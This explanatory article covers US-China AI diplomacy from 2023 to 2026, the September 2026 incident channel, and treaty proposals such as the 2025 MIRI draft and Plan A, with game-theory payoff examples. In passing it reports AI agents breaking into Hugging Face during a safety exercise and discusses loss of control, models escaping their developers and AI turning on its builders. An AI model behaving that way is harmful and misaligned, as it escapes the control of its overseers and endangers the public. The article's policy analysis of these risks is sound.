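# Whether the United States and China can agree an AI treaty, and the case for sharing AI incidents instead

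## What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The two governments have talked on and off about the dangers of AI since 2023, and people who follow the talks disagree about what they should aim for. Some want a comprehensive treaty, a binding agreement that limits how countries develop or use AI and includes rules for checking compliance. Others think such a treaty is out of reach for now and would start with an incident channel, an agreed way for each side to tell the other about a serious AI malfunction, theft, misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that a system acts in ways its operators do not intend and cannot promptly stop. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, but they have not agreed to any limit on what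 either may build.

### Forms of agreement

Agreements between governments differ in how firmly they bind and in how many people must consent. In the United States, the most demanding form is a treaty in the constitutional sense. The president negotiates it but can ratify it only after two thirds of the senators present vote for it, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties.

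American presidents more often use executive agreements, which avoid the two-thirds Senate vote. Some rest on an ordinary act or joint resolution of Congress, which needs only a simple majority in each house. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers this way. Others rest on the president's own powers. Both kinds are as binding under international law as a ratified treaty, so the difference is mostly domestic. It could still matter a good deal for AI, because a US arms control statute forbids the government to commit to limiting its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with authority from Congress. Nobody has settled whether a frontier model counts as an armament, but a president who wanted to give up a military use of AI would probably need votes in Congress.

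Political commitments rank below these and have no legal force, so either side can drop one without breaking the law. A joint statement is stronger than a fact sheet or "readout" because the two sides have to agree on a single text. Each government writes its own fact sheets and readouts and can leave out whatever it likes.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that makes each side less likely to misread the other but doesn't limit what either may build. A channel for sharing AI incidents would be one. Such measures can take any of these legal forms, and governments have written some into binding agreements and left others as loose understandings.

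"Sharing incidents" can refer to three activities that require very different things from a government. Information sharing is regular and general, with officials meeting on scheduled dates to compare testing methods or past failures. Incident notification is a voluntary, factual message about one event. Incident response is joint work on the event itself, such as tracing a runaway program or shutting down the servers it runs on. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, describes how nearly 700 AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents were built on models from the American company OpenAI. If the platform had been Chinese, a notification would have been a message from Washington giving the time, the target and the likely cause. A joint response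 would have required American and Chinese engineers to look at the same logs, which few governments would readily let a rival do.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

On 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold bilateral talks on the risks of advanced AI. Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about such risks, at a British summit two weeks earlier.

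That meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and it went badly. The United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss the hazards of advanced systems. China sent mainly political officials, who turned the talk to US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and others, as well as their access to some models. The two sides issued separate summaries and held no second round while Biden was in office.

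Biden and Xi themselves made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint text, but both governments included the commitment in their own accounts of the meeting. The two leaders gave up little, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. The wording does not cover harder cases, such as an AI system that interprets early-warning data or recommends a reply to an attack. The leaders also did not provide for verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. It is hard to see how they could have, because the promise concerns who decides inside a command post.

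### Beijing, May 2026

Eighteen months passed before the two governments agreed anything further on AI, and by then Donald Trump was president. In the spring of 2026, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed officials with its unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Trump travelled to Beijing soon afterwards, in May.

The clearest public account of the summit's outcome on AI came from the Chinese side. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said on 19 May that the two heads of state had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. He gave no date and named no participants or topics. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) leads with a shared wish for "a constructive relationship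 of strategic stability" and presents the summit as a gain for farmers, workers and industry.

The new institutions that came out of Beijing were a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the boards as "a management device" that does not cover AI, advanced semiconductors or export controls. AI therefore had to be handled separately, and in May the two governments agreed only to talk about it. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford University, was cautious about how much the newly announced channels for dialogue would yield.

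Reuters reported on 21 July that an official AI dialogue was in preparation, according to Asia Times (2026), which expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda in Washington. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage.

### Washington, September 2026

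The groundwork for the Washington summit was done by trade negotiators.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers tariffs and commerce, with one sentence on AI at the end. Bessent pressed for the incident channel that weekend, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

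Trump himself showed less interest. Before the summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China took the same position. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes him alongside Xi, who called on both countries to keep the development of AI "always under human control".

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account late on the last evening as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's reprint, *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has the sentences on AI at the very end. The Chinese account followed on 26 September in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The table compares Xinhua's wording with the American text as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump,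 Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | White House fact sheet, in The Korea Times | Chinese account, in Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "The two countries established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agreed to establish a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
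| Next meeting | "will occur by November 2026" | "to be held in November" |
| Channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The two versions are nearly the same in substance, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording beforehand. Both governments promise a dialogue, which is information sharing, and a channel, which would be the natural way to notify each other of incidents. Neither text requires them to report anything or commits them to act jointly. The versions differ slightly on the timing of the dialogue. The White House described it as already existing, while Xinhua wrote of an agreement to create it. Yet both refer to a "next" meeting, as though one had already taken place, and the most likely candidate is the New York talks of 20 September.

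The open disagreement is over what to call AI. The US government now writes "super intelligence" (SI) where nearly everyone else writes AI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. According to the fact sheet, the two leaders agreed to use the new term. China replied politely but did not commit to using it. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports a Chinese spokesperson's statement that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of words. Chinese officials continued to say AI.

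The wording may be harmless, since US officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. But the term's older meaning is a system far more capable than people in almost every field. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover very little that exists today, and a government could use this as an excuse for not having called.

China accepted a narrower arrangement than it had wanted, but it has not given up on a broader one. At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 28 September, a journalist noted that Beijing had long favoured a comprehensive approach, with ethical guidelines and procedures for keeping AI under human control, while Washington preferred a limited one built on safety and early warning. The journalist added that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. Guo did not dispute the comparison in his answer, reported in etnet's *中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*.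 He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to talk with the United States. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he also gives the bilateral talks a supporting role.

Trump played down the result. He told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that the leaders had not spent much time on the matter, though Al Bayan reported that he had just called the talks on it lengthy. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest outcome might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

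### The state of the channel

Very little about the channel is public. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report published two days after the announcement, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start operating, which incidents would justify a call, or what each side would tell the other. Berkowitz noted the same uncertainty about incidents and notifications.

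The two governments have not publicly named a host for the channel either. Bessent has been its chief American advocate, but a finance ministry is an odd place to receive an urgent message about a runaway AI agent. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutions. He also said that each government would need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents to it before the two sides could settle on a threshold for telling each other.

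Six weeks after the summit, the two countries were still setting up the channel. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue as established but said the two countries "are establishing" the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, which would be the kind of information sharing that the Geneva talks had failed to start. He had earlier floated topics that go further. Yeni Şafak reported in September that future discussions could cover protocols for responding to critical threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Such protocols would be a first step towards incident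 response, but so far they are only a possible topic for discussion.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

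Taken at face value, this goes well beyond Lima, where the leaders spoke only of nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is much thinner. No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, VOA reported the following week, so the public record of it is an American official's answers in a television interview. In the remarks that Xinhua attributed to Xi, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said more generally that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning military decisions.

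Bessent's own formula is also ambiguous. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target or a ship's automatic defence against a missile, but "major military actions" might not. The difference matters because the US military is expanding its work on autonomous warfare. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Without a written text, each government can adopt whichever reading suits its programmes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless someone defines which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations, leaving humans involved in name only.

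After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. Trump did not say what the guardrails were. Bessent distinguished the military understanding from the commercial race, in which he insisted that the United States must stay ahead. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, The Straits Times reported.

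It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. The Korea Times had taken the fact sheet's reference to a next exchange to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, while VOA had expected talks around or during the APEC summit. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen talks would advance the dialogue, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Press accounts from the days after the summit describe what Trump and Xi told each other but mention no separate session of officials, exchange of testing methods or opening date for the channel. If the leaders' conversation was the November round, its only reported results on AI are Bessent's unwritten understanding and Trump's unspecified guardrails. If officials met separately, their names and conclusions have not become public.

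## The case for a binding treaty

People who want a comprehensive treaty argue that if a developer lost control of a system far more capable than people, its own country would suffer along with everyone else's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, contrasts this with nuclear weapons in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A country's warheads are extremely unlikely to go off on its own soil, whereas he thinks that under current conditions advanced AI is more likely than not to turn on the people who built it. He also argues that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but that a superintelligence would be useful for that too.

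Many experts put the risk much lower than he does, but the argument still holds at lower odds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), bases its case on a 10% chance of human extinction. They point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

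Supporters of a treaty also argue that nobody will slow down alone. PauseAI, a campaign group, says that countries and companies can't be expected to give up a competitive advantage unless their rivals do the same. On 8 September 2026, Bessent used the same reasoning to reject a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Supporters of a treaty accept his premise but conclude that the two countries have to stop together, under rules that let each check on the other.

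### The payoffs of racing and restraint

An example shows how much depends on whether the danger reaches the country that races. Suppose each government either restrains its AI companies or lets them race, and each outcome has an illustrative score for each country, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
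| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't help, because each side does better by breaking it.

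Inspection can help deter cheating. Suppose there is a probability *q* that one side catches the other cheating early enough to resume racing, which leaves both with 1. Cheating on a partner who complies is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, on average. That is less than the 3 from complying when *q* is above one third. With these numbers, inspectors can miss just under two thirds of cheating and still make it a losing choice, as long as they catch the rest in time.

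Now suppose a lone racer gets only 2, because it may lose control of what it builds. Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half. Neither country would now gain by switching alone, whether both are restraining or both are racing. A treaty would then mainly have to convince each government that the other will keep to it.

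If anything, these scores overrate racing, since a danger to one country racing alone should also exist when both race. If the score for both racing falls from 1 to ½, restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one third.

All this depends on what leaders believe. If American officials think they can race safely, their score for racing alone goes back to 4, and they race whatever China does. Chinese officials who expect this will race too, even if they fear the danger themselves. So both governments have to take the danger seriously, and each has to know that the other does.

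The example also leaves out much of the real situation. Each government would have to restrain several competing companies. One country is ahead and would give up more by stopping. The governments would also face the choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can respond if the other cheats, unless cheating once is enough to win outright.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about the United States slowing down first. He told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so China would slow down if the United States did. If he is right, a country that restrains alone does better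 than 0.

### The November 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty is the most detailed so far. Any state could join, and the drafters expect that nearly all would if the United States and China led the way. Those two would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day, subject to a veto by either country. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

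Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a state. The drafters suggest it could follow the rules and admit inspectors without signing, as it already does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

The central limit is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

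These limits are low. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about four times that limit. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

To enforce the limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites and hand over a register of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision.

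The chip rule supports the training limit because somebody with a hidden cluster just under the permitted size could not do a large training run quickly. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

That protection would weaken if researchers kept finding better methods. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without asking permission. So the draft also forbids research that would make general AI systems more capable. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and that governments could check on them through interviews,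 whistleblowers and ordinary spying. They admit they dislike this part of the plan.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could request a challenge inspection, which is a site visit at short notice. The council must approve each inspection, and Article III requires it to act by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a visit to its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by encouraging both countries to keep gathering intelligence on each other.

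Enforcement starts with diplomacy, sanctions and a ban on selling chips to countries outside the treaty. If those fail, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher includes destroying infrastructure among the options. Such threats might stop a small country, but they would be much less believable against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. For those two countries, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side starts racing again.

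The drafters want the agreement to last until researchers have a record of solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They think this could take decades. A country that withdrew sooner would presumably lose access to chips that could lead to superintelligence, because Article I allows only parties to own or run them. But the drafters concede that leaders might one day fear a rival's secret project more than the end of the treaty. They also concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology, surrendering the American lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors.

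### Plan A

Kokotajlo's group wants a deal that slows AI progress without stopping it. Its proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July, is a long scenario. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, describes it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if left alone. In 2028 and 2029, the American government must choose between racing China and making a deal with it. It chooses the deal, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead.

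*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country first publishes a declaration of its computing infrastructure. Developers everywhere then stop training new models for a time, probably under checks that allow data centres to run only existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and training methods. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

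From then on, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they hold it at the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains why both governments might agree. Both fear losing control of AI, and China, which is behind, would gain from an enforced tie. He also explains why he and his coauthors don't simply want to stop AI development. They think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and they calculate that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them for a secret project, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before a secret project succeeds or the two governments fall out. They also offer a longer halt, "Plan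 S", but think even a good version might collapse within about ten years.

Plan A differs most from the 2025 draft on research. Scher and colleagues want to stop people from finding better algorithms, while Plan A would have companies publish the ones they find so that outsiders can judge whether the work is safe. A commenter on the announcement objected that publication could spread a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo's side replied that restricting what researchers may say to one another would make it harder for the public to assess the danger, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them.

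Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a more serious difficulty. Under the deal, companies stop improving their software but keep building data centres, so the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement broke down in 2040, the race would resume with about 10,000 times as much computing power.

Under a treaty proposal called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the treaty collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them. Neither government seems likely to put its most valuable industry within easy reach of its rival's army.

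Another critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes Plan A for explaining how the two governments would see each other's work without giving a procedure for deciding what to do about it. The 2025 draft at least has a council and a veto. Kokotajlo instead compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which staffs who distrusted each other were in constant contact about the next move. Such an arrangement would depend less on a treaty text than on hundreds of officials on each side talking every day. But the wartime allies already had a common enemy, and the United States and China don't yet agree that uncontrolled AI is one.

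### Conditional treaties and a joint laboratory

Governments could sign a conditional treaty now without first agreeing on how great the danger is. Its limits would take effect only if agreed danger signs appeared, such as a model that escapes its developer's control or automates most AI research. In the payoffs above, a government could still believe that a lone racer gets 4, while promising to act differently if evidence lowers that number to 2.

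Agreeing on the signs and noticing them in time would be difficult. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found that the Chinese use many different definitions of "loss of control". The developer would also see the evidence first and would have a commercial reason to play it down. Scher and colleagues reject waiting altogether. They argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of its successors, and that chips would have spread to more places in the meantime. This objection is strong for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and nobody can recall them.

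In a joint laboratory, American and Chinese researchers would build the most advanced AI systems together under shared control, and both governments would forbid anyone else to build them. Neither country would be able to race ahead alone or need to guess what the other was building. But a ban on outside projects would need nearly the same inspections as a treaty, and the laboratory could still lose control of what it built. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project among existing proposals but prefer a halt, because nobody knows how to align advanced AI, whoever runs the laboratory. They allow for a globally monitored project later, as one of the conditions for lifting the halt.

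Sharing a laboratory also means sharing the technology, which export controls exist to prevent. A government that won't sell advanced chips to China is unlikely to design models with it. Plan A partly avoids this problem, since the existing companies would keep competing in both countries.

### Steps short of a treaty

In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Center for American Progress. They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They urged the US government to support international efforts to set a deliberate pace for automated AI development, but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace as soon as possible. Neither company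 adopted a formal pause in response.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific in September. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

Center for American Progress tried to turn the idea of pacing into an agenda for the September talks with China. It did not expect a treaty. It argued that the two governments needed "mutual self-interest" and not trust, and it proposed five results:

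1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment and control
5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi

The second proposal takes its wording from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which had asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition. The think tank wanted to respond with a narrow definition that could be widened later. That would begin a conditional treaty. On the fourth proposal, the think tank argued that the United States might gain by publishing its safety research even if China did not, since safer Chinese models would also be safer for Americans.

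The September summit produced only the incident channel, which is close to the red phone on the list of five, and a date for further talks. Neither government said those talks would cover the pace of development. The two governments accepted the parts of the list that don't limit what their companies can build.

### The reply to "politically impossible"

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Supporters of a treaty no longer treat that as settled, because officials' positions changed considerably in 2026. The Center for American Progress reported that by September the Trump administration, which had opposed regulating AI, was secretly running a de facto licensing system for frontier models. The administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and had persuaded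 OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

The companies' positions changed too. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast in August that, until recently, the companies had basically planned to race ahead without slowing down for safety, but that their response to the employees' letter had encouraged him. Diplomacy also advanced, from a bare agreement to talk in May to Trump's "joint guardrails" in November.

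Advocates also think Beijing has an interest that could lead it to go further. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party, whose first concern is to stay in power, probably fears an uncontrolled American model more than a Chinese one. If so, it has reason to ask what Washington is doing about American companies. Even Bessent based his refusal to pause on a prediction about China, which a Chinese offer would test.

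This evidence shows that positions can change quickly after a fright, but not that they are changing towards a treaty. The American measures controlled who could use a finished model, and Washington could reverse them on its own because they were domestic. None of them limited training or gave China a right to inspect anything.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, nothing important happens until the US and Chinese governments make a deal, and he told Lawfare that he may regret writing it that way. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules, because there is already demand for such rules at home.

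Plan A puts the chance that something like it will happen at 5% to 20%. Alexander defends planning for a treaty anyway, using an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what happens next.

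## The case that a treaty is out of reach for now

People who think a comprehensive treaty is out of reach usually give three reasons: neither government wants one, neither could trust the other to keep it, and it would be a bad deal even if both kept it. Each can be true without the others. A government might want limits but not trust the other side to keep them, or trust the other side and still think it does better without a deal. The three reasons also depend on different things. A bad accident could change what leaders want within weeks, but trust depends on what each side can check, and the value of the deal depends on how far ahead the United States is.

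### What the two governments want

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, according to Mint's *AI to dominate Trump-Xi Jinping talks?*. Later that month he argued at the United Nations against efforts to stifle AI, as NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is* reported. He preferred to rely on American prosecutors, writing "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice) in a post quoted in Reuters' *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). On 29 September, four days after Xi's state visit ended, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would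 hurt US companies*.

Bessent has done more than anyone else in Washington for the dialogue, but he too rules out slowing down. He rejected a pause at an event on 8 September and said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that his November speech on the dialogue contained no commitment to slow development.

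Congress is another obstacle. In a full Senate, 34 members can block a treaty, and neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. An executive agreement approved by Congress would be easier to pass, but congressional leaders have been no more eager than the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. But the votes matter only if a president asks for them, and Trump has shown no sign of doing so.

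China's main objection is that limits would keep it behind. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Amodei's essay gave them grounds for this suspicion, because he combined his call for pacing with calls for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

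*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a study by Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that most of those attacks were about how Amodei talked about China, and few had much to do with pacing. They argue that if someone presents a policy proposal together with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will answer the attack. Among Chinese technologists and policy experts more widely, they found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether his plan could work, but not outright rejection. Some influential experts told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Private conversations can't show how common that view is, or whether Xi shares it.

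Chinese companies also have a practical reason to keep developing AI. American developers worry that AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can follow. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are working on self-improving AI too, but have less computing power and think that moment is still far off. They see no crisis that requires them to slow down, and they want to narrow the gap with American models. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

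Gao Wen, who sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "Development is paramount". The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Supporters of a treaty also want to restrict those systems. Their main difference with Gao is that they want limits on training before such systems exist. Supporters of a conditional treaty disagree with them on the same point.

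Each government claims that a slowdown would help the other. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Chinese state media see a plot to preserve American dominance. Trump is thinking of a slowdown in which American companies stop and Chinese ones carry on, while Chinese commentators are thinking of one in which China is short of chips and American companies keep their lead. A treaty that bound both countries equally would answer Trump's objection, provided China complied. It would answer less of Beijing's, because China would be stopping while behind and would stay behind.

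### China's conditions for talks

China's most specific terms came on 30 August 2026 from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes two conditions for "substantive" discussions: the two sides would have to jointly distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States would have to prove that the rules it proposed applied equally to its own companies. The Center for American Progress quotes a translation in which the account says Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

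The think tank argues that the United States has already met most of the condition about its own companies. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, and the administration's licensing system restricts American open-weight models but exempts Chinese ones. That assessment seems generous, because the audits are more than a year away and only a single state will require them. The administration has also kept its licensing rules secret, so Chinese officials can't see what they require.

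Despite the conditions, the two governments announced a dialogue less than four weeks later. Beijing may have meant the conditions as an opening position, or it may be saving them for any talks about actual limits. The demand that the two countries draw the line together would be hard to avoid in such talks, because Chinese officials suspect that Washington uses "safety" to mean keeping China behind.

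### What each side could trust

How much trust a treaty needs depends on what each country expects to lose if the other cheats. In the earlier example, a country that restrains while the other races scores 0. Bessent's remarks suggest that he would put that outcome far lower. Suppose it scores −8 and the other scores stay as they were when a lone racer got 2. If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains, restraint is then worth 3*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 8, and racing is still worth 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.9, compared with one half before. A government can therefore fear AI and still race unless it is nearly certain that its rival will restrain.

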